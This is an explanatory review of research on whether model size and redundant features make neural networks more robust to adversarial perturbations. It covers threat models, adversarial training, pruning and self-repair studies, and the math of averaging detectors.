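# Model size, redundant features and adversarial robustness in neural networks

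## The argument that larger networks are more robust

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or an email, into an output by passing it through layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the numbers used in that arithmetic, called weights or parameters, until the outputs are mostly right. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice can make a network name the wrong object in a photograph. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving right answers when somebody makes such changes on purpose.

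Networks have grown much larger since then, which has improved them on most measures, and many researchers expected it to make them more robust too. That expectation is partly extrapolation and partly based on a more specific argument that a larger network has room to store the same information several times, so an attacker has more to defeat.

### Attacks, limits and scores

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, within a stated limit, so that a model gets it wrong although the correct answer is still the same. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) writes the limit as $D(x, x') \le \epsilon$, which means that the distance $D$ between the original input $x$ and the altered input $x'$ may not exceed a small number $\epsilon$. The limit is necessary because an attacker who may shift every pixel by more than half the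 brightness range can turn any photograph uniformly grey and so fool any classifier (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, 2017).

A threat model specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the model. The most common one for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, sets the limit at 8/255. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may independently raise or lower each of the 3,072 values in a picture by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range. In the usual "white-box" version, the attacker also has the network's weights; a "black-box" attacker has only the model's outputs, or even less information. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers do not confine themselves to 8 steps per pixel, but defend the limit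 because a model that fails even this narrow test will almost certainly fail more realistic ones.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the threat model. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) gives the ideal definition, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation, but nobody can compute this exactly for a large network. Researchers instead run good attacks and count the inputs still classified correctly, so a published figure is an upper bound that a better attack can only lower. One defence on the public RobustBench leaderboard scored 18.50% against the standard set of attacks and 7.40% against a more careful attack.

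As of April 2026, the same leaderboard listed an ordinarily trained network that correctly classified 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 0.0% of images attacked at the 8/255 limit. The top entry correctly classified 93.68% of unaltered images and 73.71% of attacked ones.

Studies of language models more often report the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs handled correctly before an attack that the model handles wrongly after it. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) explains that inputs the model already got wrong are excluded because those errors may reflect a lack of ability rather than robustness. The rate can be calculated from accuracy with and without the attack. For the top CIFAR-10 entry it is $1 - 73.71/93.68$, or about 21%, and for the ordinarily trained network it is 100%.

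Neither number is meaningful without its threat model, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics and related systems, warns against comparing success rates across threat models. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fits a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from size, data or compute, in which each tenfold increase in parameters cuts the attack success rate by about 13 percentage points. This is limited evidence that larger networks resist targeted attacks, because the success rate is averaged over random perturbations, geometric masks and standard collections of corrupted images, which are mostly not designed to fool the particular network under test. A model can become much better at tolerating such damage and still fail against attacks at 8/255.

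### Training against the attack

The standard defence is adversarial training: training a model on attacked inputs, produced against the model itself as it learns. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two opponents:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x$ for an input with correct label $y$, $\delta$ for the perturbation, $S$ for the set of perturbations that the threat model allows, and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change to each image that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that change. In practice the two alternate. For CIFAR-10, the team altered each training image in seven small steps to increase the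 loss, kept the result inside the 8-step limit, and then updated the weights on the altered image. Their wide network reached 87.3% accuracy on unaltered images and 45.8% under a longer, 20-step attack.

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as having a built-in weakness, because the trainer must know $S$ in advance and real attackers do not disclose theirs.

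### Size and features

A network can be larger in width (the number of units, or dimensions, in a layer), depth (the number of layers) or parameter count (the number of weights). The parameter count depends on both width and depth, but not equally. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, doubling the depth roughly doubles the number of weights, while doubling the width roughly quadruples it. The model names on the leaderboard include both depth and width. A WideResNet-28-10, for example, has 28 layers, each about ten times as wide as in the base design. The redundancy argument is mainly about width, but studies of language models usually report only parameter counts, so the evidence does not always measure the kind of size the argument is about.

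A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as fur or a negative tone. Researchers usually model it as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, which are the values the layer's units take for a given input. If $h$ is the list of activations and $w$ is the feature's direction, the strength of the feature is the dot product $w \cdot h$. An attack that changes the activations by $\Delta$ changes the feature's strength by $w \cdot \Delta$. For a given size of $\Delta$, the effect is greatest when $\Delta$ points along $w$ and zero when it is at right angles to $w$.

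### Three meanings of redundancy

Redundancy means that more units or cues carry the same information than the task needs. Writers use the word for at least three arrangements, and evidence for one is poor evidence for the others.

Duplicated units respond almost identically to every input. In image networks, researchers look for them among feature maps, the grids of values each filter produces as it passes over an image. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022), for instance, groups feature maps whose similarity exceeds 0.95 and counts the surplus maps.

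A layer can also spread information so widely that any large subset of its units is sufficient, even though no two units are alike. Suppose that each of 1,000 units provides weak and slightly different evidence that a picture shows a dog, and the next layer adds up this evidence. If 300 units are removed, the sum still favours the dog. Deleting units would therefore reveal a great deal of redundancy that a search for near-identical pairs would miss.

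The input itself also contains independent cues. A school bus has a colour, a shape and a usual setting, and each points to the same answer. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) disputes the common belief that adding features always helps. The paper compares the features a classifier uses with those used by an oracle, which is whoever decides the correct answer, typically a person. It proves, under its assumptions, that a classifier with any unnecessary feature fails its strict standard of robustness. Intuitively, an attacker can move the input along the unnecessary feature, which the classifier uses but the person ignores.

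### The argument, premise by premise

The redundancy argument runs as follows:

1. A larger network stores more copies of each feature.
2. The copies fail independently, so a perturbation that corrupts one copy need not corrupt the next.
3. An attacker must therefore defeat many copies at once, within the same limit.
4. So robustness rises with size.

The argument is attractive because redundancy reduces errors when copies of a feature fail independently. If each copy fails one time in ten and the network uses the majority result, three copies give a wrong answer 2.8% of the time and eleven copies about 0.03% of the time. Engineers put spare sensors on aircraft for the same reason.

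Both opening premises are open to challenge. On the first, *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out that larger models also have more features to store. Text from the internet contains a long tail of useful concepts, and a bigger model may use its extra room for rarer concepts instead of spare copies of common ones. On the second, the one-in-ten calculation applies to accidents, but an attacker who has the weights can search for a single change that hits every copy.

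The three meanings of redundancy also affect the premises differently, and a meaning that makes one premise more plausible can make another less so. Extra width most obviously produces duplicated units, but these compute nearly the same function of the same pixels, so they are the least likely to fail independently. Separate cues in the input are much more likely to fail independently, but a larger network doesn't add cues to the image and can at best learn to use more of those already there.

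Two related arguments also conclude that larger networks are more robust, but they do not depend on redundant copies of features. The first is that extra width may let a network keep its feature directions further apart, so that changing one feature affects the others less. The second is that a function that fits its training data and changes only gently between data points may need many more parameters than one that only fits the data. Proponents of this result call it a law of robustness.

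### Who expected scale to help, and who doubted it

Mądry and colleagues gave the expectation some early experimental support. They reasoned that a classifier needs a more complicated boundary between classes to correctly label every altered image in a box around each original than to label only the originals, and that a more complicated boundary requires more capacity. They tested this on handwritten digits by repeatedly doubling the size of a tiny network. Under ordinary training, the larger versions resisted a weak, one-step attack somewhat better. Under adversarial training against a strong attack, small networks gave the same answer for every image, although they could learn the digits well under ordinary training.

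*Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) studies a simplified model in which an attack works by adding the network's stored features to the input. It tentatively suggests that this mechanism could explain why larger networks are often more robust.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, says that people who work on the risks of advanced AI had often assumed robustness would come naturally as systems became more capable and general. The essay treats this as plausible, since adversarial examples might be a symptom of incompetence. A system that reached human level would presumably have learned representations at least as good as a human's, and would then be no easier to fool. Pre-training, the initial phase of learning from a large general body of data, does make image classifiers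 more robust.

The essay's main evidence against the hope that more capable systems will be robust comes from Go. FAR.AI researchers and their collaborators trained an opponent against KataGo, a program that plays better than any human, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games. The team chose Go because they expected it to be hard for an attacker, since players must resist an opponent to win. This is good evidence that superhuman skill does not guarantee robustness. It is weaker evidence about size, because KataGo's network is small next to a modern language model, and the essay's argument is about capability in general. The essay put the chance of solving adversarial robustness before transformative AI (AI that reshapes the world economy) at 20%, after it at 45%, and never at 35%. It set a low bar for "solved", requiring only that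 nobody can practically exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe.

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI later judged that larger pre-training runs without adversarial training had brought "limited (if any)" improvement. They also quoted Nicholas Carlini's summary of the field: "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested reward models, which score the answers of other language models, at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to fool, and sentence-insertion attacks worked better the larger the model was. Three sizes from one family are limited evidence, but they show that larger models are not always more robust.

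In the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave (2024) of FAR.AI argues that the failure of 10,000 papers to solve adversarial robustness does not show that scale will fail too, because other problems resisted a decade of clever research and then gave way to more computing power and data. However, Gleave's team found that scale had a weak and noisy benefit in language models without adversarial training.

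### Necessary, helpful or enough

Some of this disagreement arises because people who say that "scale matters for robustness" may mean any of three things.

People who say larger networks are more robust may mean that size is necessary, so that no small network can reach a given robust accuracy. The collapsed digit classifiers support this for the networks and the limit in that experiment, and the law of robustness is a claim of the same type. Such claims imply nothing about how a large network will behave.

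The claim that larger networks are more robust may mean that a larger network scores better on robustness when the training method and threat model are held fixed. The size of this improvement matters more than its direction. The FAR.AI essay proposes comparing how fast robustness and capability rise with scale. If robustness rises more slowly, the gap between the two will widen, even though each increase in size helps.

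Or they may mean that ordinary training will produce a robust network if the network is large enough. On RobustBench, a WideResNet-28-10 with ordinary training has a robust accuracy of 0.0%, while the same architecture reaches 67.31% after adversarial training with 20 million extra synthetic images. The first network's failure is therefore not due to a lack of capacity. A far larger network might still become robust without special training, but this comparison gives no reason to expect it.

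A weaker claim is that scale is enough when combined with simple defences. This is closer to what AI developers do, since they rarely release a model without some safety training. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) ask whether this combination is sufficient and, if not, how large a gap remains. Evidence that larger models gain more from adversarial training would support this weaker claim but would not affect the claim that scale is enough with ordinary training.

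## Do larger networks store redundant features?

The redundancy argument assumes that a larger network stores more copies of each feature. Researchers test this mainly by deleting parts of a trained network and measuring its remaining accuracy. They also measure overlap directly by checking how well the activations of some units predict those of others. Neither method involves an attacker, so the results concern only what a network stores. The evidence is fairly consistent for image classifiers and much less so for language models.

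### Groups of neurons that repeat one another

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, studied the last hidden layer, whose activations the network converts directly into an answer. They trained image classifiers of increasing width. In the widest, they kept a random "chunk" of the neurons in this layer and set the others to zero without retraining, and repeated this for 500 random chunks of each size. The layer had 512 neurons in the CIFAR-10 network and 1,024 in the network for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

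Small chunks did badly, and each added neuron helped a great deal. Beyond a critical size, a chunk did about as well as a complete network of the same width, and its error on new images followed a simple rule:

$$\text{error}(w) - \text{error}_\infty \propto w^{-1/2}$$

Here $w$ is the number of neurons in the chunk, and $\text{error}_\infty$ is the error of 20 of the widest networks averaged together. Quadrupling the chunk halves the excess error. Averaging independent measurements reduces error at the same rate. For example, the mean of four thermometer readings with independent errors has half the typical error of a single reading. The critical size was about 50 neurons for telling odd handwritten digits from even ones, 100 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. The 512 neurons of the CIFAR-10 network thus make up about five groups, each of which can do the task alone.

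The team also tried to reconstruct the whole layer from a chunk with a fitted linear formula. Above the critical size, this worked almost perfectly, and the small remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated, as they would be if the chunks differed only by independent noise. Doimo and colleagues call such chunks clones. Each clone is a group of 50 to 200 neurons, which may all be different from one another.

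Clones appeared only when training included weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small, and continued until the network made no mistakes on its training images. The CIFAR-10 network reached that point after about 160 passes through the data, and its larger chunks needed about 20 more. Without weight decay, the excess error no longer followed the square-root rule and the reconstruction errors stayed correlated. Widening only the last layer of a narrow network did not make that layer redundant. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) links the critical size to the width at which a full network first fits its training data without error.

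The second condition fails on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Doimo and colleagues widened a ResNet-50, a standard image network, until its last layer had 8,192 neurons. The network still misclassified about 8% of its training images, and they found no clones. Even half the layer could not reconstruct the other half well. So whether a network is large enough for spare copies depends on how much it has to learn. Language models generally do not fit their training text perfectly either, so this result gives little reason to expect clones in them.

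### Surplus units of two kinds

An earlier study, *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019), measured how the number of surplus units grows as networks widen. It distinguished two kinds of unit. A network can lose a prunable unit with little change in its answers. A redundant unit, in the paper's narrower sense, has an activation that equals a weighted sum of the activations of other units in its layer.

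The team counted prunable units by deleting random sets of units to find how many they could remove before 20% of the network's answers changed. They counted redundant units using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. If 60 directions account for 95% of the variation in a layer of 100 units, 40 units are redundant.

A unit can be redundant without being prunable. Suppose that a layer contains two identical copies of a unit, and that the next layer multiplies one copy by 5 and the other by −4. Together they contribute exactly what one copy with a weight of 1 would. Each copy is redundant, but deleting the second makes the contribution five times too large. Casper and colleagues use a general version of this construction to prove that redundancy and prunability can arise separately. It also undermines the redundancy argument's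 assumption that a network with a spare copy can lose one without harm.

In experiments on several image networks, with widths ranging from a quarter of the standard size to four times it, doubling the width more than doubled the number of prunable units, redundant units or both in nearly every case. The balance between the two depended on the variance of the random initial weights. Some networks developed strongly correlated units as they widened, while others that differed only in their initial weights developed few.

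Casper and colleagues found, however, that the number of non-surplus units also kept increasing with width, though more slowly than the network as a whole. Suppose doubling a layer from 100 to 200 units raises the number of surplus units from 10 to 25. The number of non-surplus units then rises from 90 to 175, which is slightly less than double.

Networks that had memorised images with random labels also developed surplus units, so these units are not necessarily copies of anything useful. Weight decay had only a modest effect on the surplus, whereas it was essential for the clones that Doimo and colleagues found. The two findings are compatible because a layer can contain many units that are weighted sums of others without dividing into groups that differ only by independent noise.

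### The share of a layer that a task needs

Engineers often freeze a network trained on ImageNet and train a linear classifier on its last hidden layer for a new task. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) tested how many of that layer's neurons the classifier needs. For CIFAR-10, a random 20% of the 2,048 neurons in a ResNet-50 gave accuracy within 5% of the full layer's. Different random selections did almost equally well, which is why the team calls the redundancy "diffused". If only a few neurons held the useful information, accuracy would have varied widely between selections.

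This seems to be because the layer's activations vary mainly along a limited number of directions, which a large enough random sample of neurons captures. Random samples of more than about 20% of the layer's neurons did nearly as well as the same number of principal components, which are by definition the directions of greatest variation.

The share of neurons a layer needs depends heavily on the task. The table gives the share that Nanda and colleagues could discard at random while keeping 90% of the full layer's accuracy.

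| Network | Neurons in layer | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Pets (37 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Flowers (102 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 80% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 90% | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 2,048 | 95% | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 95% | 80% | 80% |

Almost all of the neurons in the same ResNet-50 layer are thus surplus for recognising CIFAR-10 classes, but most are needed for recognising flowers. Nanda and colleagues suggest that tasks with more classes need more neurons. Networks pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet had more redundancy, as did adversarially trained ones. Dropout made almost no difference, even though it deletes random neurons during training and so might seem certain to encourage spare copies.

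These architectures differ in much more than width, so the table is weak evidence about size. For a cleaner comparison, the team retrained versions of ResNet-50 with narrower last layers. Redundancy decreased as the layer narrowed, and a version with only eight neurons in that layer needed roughly nine-tenths of them.

Both teams examined ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, but they used different tests, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the absence of clones. Nanda and colleagues trained a new classifier for every sample of neurons, which is a much more forgiving test than switching neurons off and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. Most of their tasks were also easier than telling 1,000 classes apart.

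### Self-repair in language models

In language models, researchers more often remove attention heads, components that carry information from one position in a text to another. Removing a head often does less damage than its normal contribution would suggest, because later components partly compensate by changing their behaviour. This effect, called self-repair, looks like the kind of backup that the redundancy argument depends on.

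Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured it in six Pythia models, a family from 410 million to 12 billion parameters trained on the same text in the same order. In the test sentences, Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to somebody, and the model must supply "Mary". The team removed the heads that retrieve the name and divided the consequences into parts:

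$$H = D - R - B - N$$

$D$ is how much the removed heads contributed to the right name's lead over the wrong one, and $H$ is how much that lead shrinks at the output. The difference, $D - H$, is repair. $R$ is the part of the repair from heads that normally lower the right name's score and now lower it less, $B$ is the part from all the other components, and $N$ is the part from a final rescaling step. All are in logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next words.

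For a fair comparison across sizes, Gupta and colleagues measured each model at the point where it had lost 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The smallest model made up for the whole loss and ended 0.05 logits above where it started. In the largest, about 0.38 logits of the loss reached the output. Repair therefore shrank with size, the opposite of what the premise predicts.

Much of this repair did not come from redundancy, though. In the smallest model, about 73% of the lost contribution came back through $R$, as heads that had been suppressing the right name suppressed it less. This doesn't involve a second copy of the feature. The largest model suppressed the name much less to begin with, so it had less suppression to remove. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues similarly that, in self-repair generally, the intact model already has the capacity to compensate and removing a component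 only reveals it.

Genuine backup also varied with model size. One head accounted for nearly all the helpful response from other heads in the 1-billion-parameter model, while it took 34 heads in the 12-billion-parameter model. Preventing those 34 from responding increased the harm by about 0.30 logits, so their response clearly helped. Yet the combined response of all the other heads restored little of the lost lead, perhaps because some of them moved in the wrong direction. These results come from one narrow task with templated sentences, and other abilities may behave differently.

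Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, found a trend in the opposite direction. They removed one attention head, turned the output of another head in the same layer up or down to whatever level best restored the model's output, and computed

$$S = 1 - \frac{\text{damage with the substitute}}{\text{damage without it}}.$$

A score of 1 means that the substitute repairs all the damage. In the Qwen2.5 family of language models, the best substitute repaired on average 27% of the damage at 1.5 billion parameters and 44% at 14 billion. The score also rose with size in image models. Part of the increase arises because larger models have more heads to choose from. When the choice was limited to two candidates, the Qwen figures were 16% and 27%, and the image models showed no steady trend.

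The two studies measure different things. Chen and colleagues chose the best substitute for each input and tuned it using the intact model's output as a guide. Gupta and colleagues recorded what the model did unaided. Larger language models may well contain more components that could replace one another, but make less use of them when unaided. This unaided behavior seems more relevant to robustness, because nobody retunes a model's heads during an attack.

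Chen and colleagues also trained small language models from scratch to separate the effects of width and depth. Widening a model from 768 to 1,152 dimensions raised the best-substitute score by 4 percentage points. Deepening it from 12 to 18 layers raised the score by only 0.3 points, although it improved text prediction. These results support the idea that redundancy comes mainly from width. However, the wider model also had more heads, and the gain from widening fell below one point with two candidates.

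*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes six neurons that together handle the word "an" and a following vowel. Removing any one of them barely changed the model's predictions. The neurons contribute unequally and can partly replace one another, which the paper calls "redundant voting". This is a good example of redundancy in a language model, but one group is not enough to tell whether such groups become more common as models get larger.

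### Removing whole layers

Language models also tolerate the loss of entire layers. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation similar to the one involving clones in image networks in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*. They found that most middle layers of the Pythia models make small changes of similar size to the running list of activations, and that these changes are smaller in deeper models. They also fitted a formula to about 200 published training results and found that the part of the loss that depends on depth fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers, with a fitted exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3.

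Averaging would produce this pattern. If $\ell$ layers make independent errors in estimating the same thing, the error of their average shrinks as $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the loss shrinks as $1/\ell$. Liu and colleagues tested the idea in small artificial networks and found the same exponent and similar layer-by-layer changes. They acknowledge that another mechanism could produce both.

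Researchers disagree about which layers are redundant. According to the survey of earlier work in *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), studies of language models often find the most redundancy in the middle-to-late layers. By contrast, *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) reports that the first few layers were critical, and removing one could destroy a model's ability to predict text. Among the later layers, removing a deeper one did more damage, both in a model of the usual design and in one that rescales its activations at a different point in each layer. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) suggests a reason for such conflicts. It argues that a layer is redundant only for a given measure of performance and a given set of test data, so changing either should change which layers appear redundant.

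There is little evidence on the effect of size. *Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs* (2026), a study of language models adapted to speech, found that larger models have longer runs of similar layers, and presented this as a sign of more excess capacity. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that models of different sizes make effective use of about the same share of their layers. Both findings can be true, because if a fixed share of layers is surplus, a model with twice as many layers has twice as many surplus ones.

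The same distinction applies to token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent pieces of text as they enter a model. *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (2025) compared the length of these lists with the number of dimensions along which they actually vary. In Pythia models with 410 million parameters or more, about 98% of the length was redundant, but this share did not rise as model size increased roughly thirtyfold.

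### New features instead of copies

The main objection to the premise is that a larger network may use its extra room for new features, and some experiments support this. *Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (Gilboa and Gur-Ari, 2019) compared wide and narrow image networks that were equally accurate on their original task. The wide ones held more information about their inputs, including features that the narrow ones lacked, and did markedly better when the researchers retrained only the last layer for a new task. *How Does Overparameterization Affect Features?* (2024) found that wide networks can learn some features that several narrow networks miss even when their units are pooled.

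In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that recur in separately trained networks. They ran two models on the same inputs and matched neurons whose activations correlated most strongly with each other. In language models of up to 30 billion parameters and image models of up to 5 billion, the number of matched neurons grew as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, so a model with ten times as many neurons has only three to five times as many matches. The matched neurons became more selective as models grew, responding to one recognisable thing, while the unmatched majority stayed less selective.

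Dravid and colleagues explain this as features competing for neurons. The most useful features get neurons nearly to themselves, and the many rarer ones share neurons in superposition, in combinations that differ from model to model. If so, most of the extra neurons in a larger model carry mixtures of additional features. However, neurons were matched only between models, and each could have only one partner, so spare copies within one model could have ended up in the growing unmatched remainder, although copies of a selective neuron should have been selective too.

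Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, examined directions instead of single neurons. They trained language models of 70 to 250 million parameters, varied the width of the feed-forward layers (which process each position in the text separately), and counted the directions along which activations varied. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$ and $p_i$ is its share of the total, their two counts are

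$$\text{hard rank} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}, \qquad \text{soft rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right).$$

The hard rank mostly counts strong directions, while the soft rank gives more weight to weak ones. Doubling the width multiplied the soft rank by 1.8 to 2.1 but the hard rank by only about 1.3 to 1.5, so the wider layers gained mainly weak directions.

Whether this counts as growing redundancy depends on the measure. *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (Bi, Zhu and Calhoun, 2025) defines redundancy as one minus the ratio of soft rank to width. By that definition, redundancy would hardly change here, but it would rise if the formula used hard rank instead. The extra units are not exact copies, because an exact copy adds no direction. But variance alone cannot show whether the weak directions are rare features,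 as the objection supposes, or the independent noise by which near-copies differ, as in the clones of Doimo and colleagues.

Neurons that seem redundant when judged by overall accuracy may be the only ones that handle certain inputs. When Nanda and colleagues discarded neurons, average accuracy hardly changed, but the loss fell mainly on a few classes. An attacker who can choose the input has an obvious reason to try inputs that depend on such neurons.

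### Which kind of redundancy grows

Of the three kinds of redundancy, the one with the best evidence is information spread so widely across a layer that many large subsets of its units are enough on their own. Tests on random chunks of a layer and on random samples of its units both find it, and it fades when researchers narrow the layer. It clearly grows with width in image networks whose task is easy for their size. In language models, the amount of surplus probably grows with size but often stays the same fraction of the model, and the only direct comparison of self-repair across sizes found less of it in larger models.

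The evidence for duplicated units is weaker. Strongly correlated units are more numerous in some wide networks, but the choice of initial weights can prevent most of them. Clones are whole groups of neurons, Casper and colleagues' redundant units need only be weighted sums of other units, and the six "an" neurons are only partly interchangeable. It is therefore too simple to say that a larger network stores more spare copies of each individual feature.

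These experiments provide little evidence about whether networks use independent cues in the input. Deleting neurons can show that the remaining ones still recognise a school bus, but not whether some rely on its colour and others on its shape. Five groups of neurons that each recognise the bus may all be responding to the same yellow pixels.

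## Why redundancy stops random noise better than a chosen perturbation

The redundancy argument's second premise, that copies of a feature fail independently, is true of faults that arise inside the copies. But an attacker changes the input, which all the copies share, so the outcome depends on how similarly they respond to the change.

Random noise must be very strong to fool most networks, yet virtually any image has a tiny chosen perturbation that does so, as Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) note in their review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*. Much of this difference has nothing to do with redundancy. A random perturbation of length $e$ in $d$ dimensions typically has a component of only $e/\sqrt{d}$ along any one direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55, and an attacker who knows which direction a detector responds to can move its output about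 55 times as far as random noise of the same length would.

### Averaging many detectors

Suppose $m$ units detect the same feature and the next layer averages their outputs. Detector $i$ computes $w_i \cdot x$, where $x$ is the input and $w_i$ is a direction of length 1 in input space. Real detectors are more complicated, but for small changes to the input, $w_i$ can stand for the detector's gradient, the direction in which its output rises fastest. The average output is $\bar{w} \cdot x$, where $\bar{w}$ is the mean of the $m$ directions.

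If each of $m$ units adds independent noise of typical size $\sigma$, the noise in their average has typical size $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. Averaging a hundred units cuts the noise to a tenth, even if their directions are identical, because the noise arises separately in each one.

A perturbation $\delta$ of length $e$ in the input moves the average by $\bar{w} \cdot \delta$. The attacker gets the largest shift, $e\,|\bar{w}|$, by pointing $\delta$ along $\bar{w}$. Let $r$ be the cosine between any two of the directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Then

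$$|\bar{w}|^2 = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} w_i \cdot w_j = \frac{m + m(m-1)\,r}{m^2} = r + \frac{1-r}{m},$$

because each of the $m$ terms that pair a detector with itself contributes 1, and each of the other $m(m-1)$ terms contributes $r$. The largest shift is therefore

$$e\sqrt{r + \frac{1-r}{m}}.$$

| Cosine $r$ | 1 detector | 100 detectors | 10,000 detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $e$ | $0.10e$ | $0.01e$ |
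| 0.1 | $e$ | $0.33e$ | $0.32e$ |
| 0.5 | $e$ | $0.71e$ | $0.71e$ |
| 1 | $e$ | $e$ | $e$ |

As $m$ grows, the shift levels off at $e\sqrt{r}$. No number of detectors resists an attack better than $1/r$ perpendicular ones would, so at $r = 0.5$ a hundred detectors resist it about as well as two perpendicular ones. At $r = 1$, the extra copies don't reduce the attack's effect, though a hundred detectors still remove nine-tenths of the noise that arises inside the units.

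Unlike noise in the units, random noise in the input does not average out across identical detectors, because they all see the same corrupted pixels. When averaging does shrink the effect of input noise, it shrinks the effect of an attack by the same factor, $|\bar{w}|$, so the attacker keeps the 55-fold advantage. Deleting neurons at random creates a fault inside the network rather than in the input, so a network can survive the loss of half a layer and still fail against a tiny change to the image.

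### What independent detectors require of the input

When $r = 0$, a hundred perpendicular detectors reduce the attacker's shift to $0.10e$, but they must also respond to ordinary inputs. An input that makes each detector respond with strength $s$ must have a component of length $s$ along each of the hundred directions, and by Pythagoras's theorem these components together have length $s\sqrt{100} = 10s$. The input must therefore contain a hundred separate cues, which is why the attacker needs a perturbation as long as $10s$ to bring the average to zero.

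Dividing one cue among more detectors doesn't protect against a chosen perturbation. Suppose the relevant part of the input has a fixed length $L$ and is spread evenly over $m$ perpendicular directions. Each detector then responds with strength $L/\sqrt{m}$, so their average response is also $L/\sqrt{m}$. An attacker's perturbation of length $e$ can shift that average by $e/\sqrt{m}$, so canceling the response takes a perturbation of length $L$ however many detectors there are.

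Suppose a school bus's colour, shape and setting are three perpendicular cues of equal strength. A network that uses all three can withstand a perturbation $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7, times as large as a network that uses only one. This is true whether it has one unit or a hundred for each cue, because extra units don't add cues to the image.

A majority vote doesn't avoid this problem either. An attacker facing a hundred perpendicular detectors can target only 51 of them, moving each by $e/\sqrt{51}$, or $0.14e$, instead of the $0.10e$ possible when moving all hundred equally.

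### Attacks that carry over to other networks

Some evidence about $r$ comes from transfer, where an attack made for one network also fools another. Separately trained networks start from different random weights and sometimes have different designs, so they should fail more independently than units within one network, which share a training run and all the earlier layers.

*Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports mean cosines between the gradients of different networks of 0.024, 0.061 and 0.185, depending on which groups of networks it compared. Unrelated directions would average zero. Even $r = 0.061$ would make any number of detectors worth at most about 16 perpendicular ones, and $r = 0.185$ would lower that limit to about five.

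However, the cosine at the original input predicts transfer better in some cases than in others. In *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018), it predicted almost perfectly how well attacks transferred between different arrangements of one defence. But *FlyHack* (2026), a study of models of the fly's visual system, also tested ordinary image networks of equal size that differed in their random starting weights. Attacks transferred between these networks 29% of the time, based on only 24 outcomes, although the mean cosine was about −0.08. If the 29% figure is reliable, one possible reason is that an attack moves away from the original input in many steps, and the gradients may agree better at later steps. In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025), success also varied greatly with the networks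 and the attack method, so a single value of $r$ is unlikely to describe all cases.

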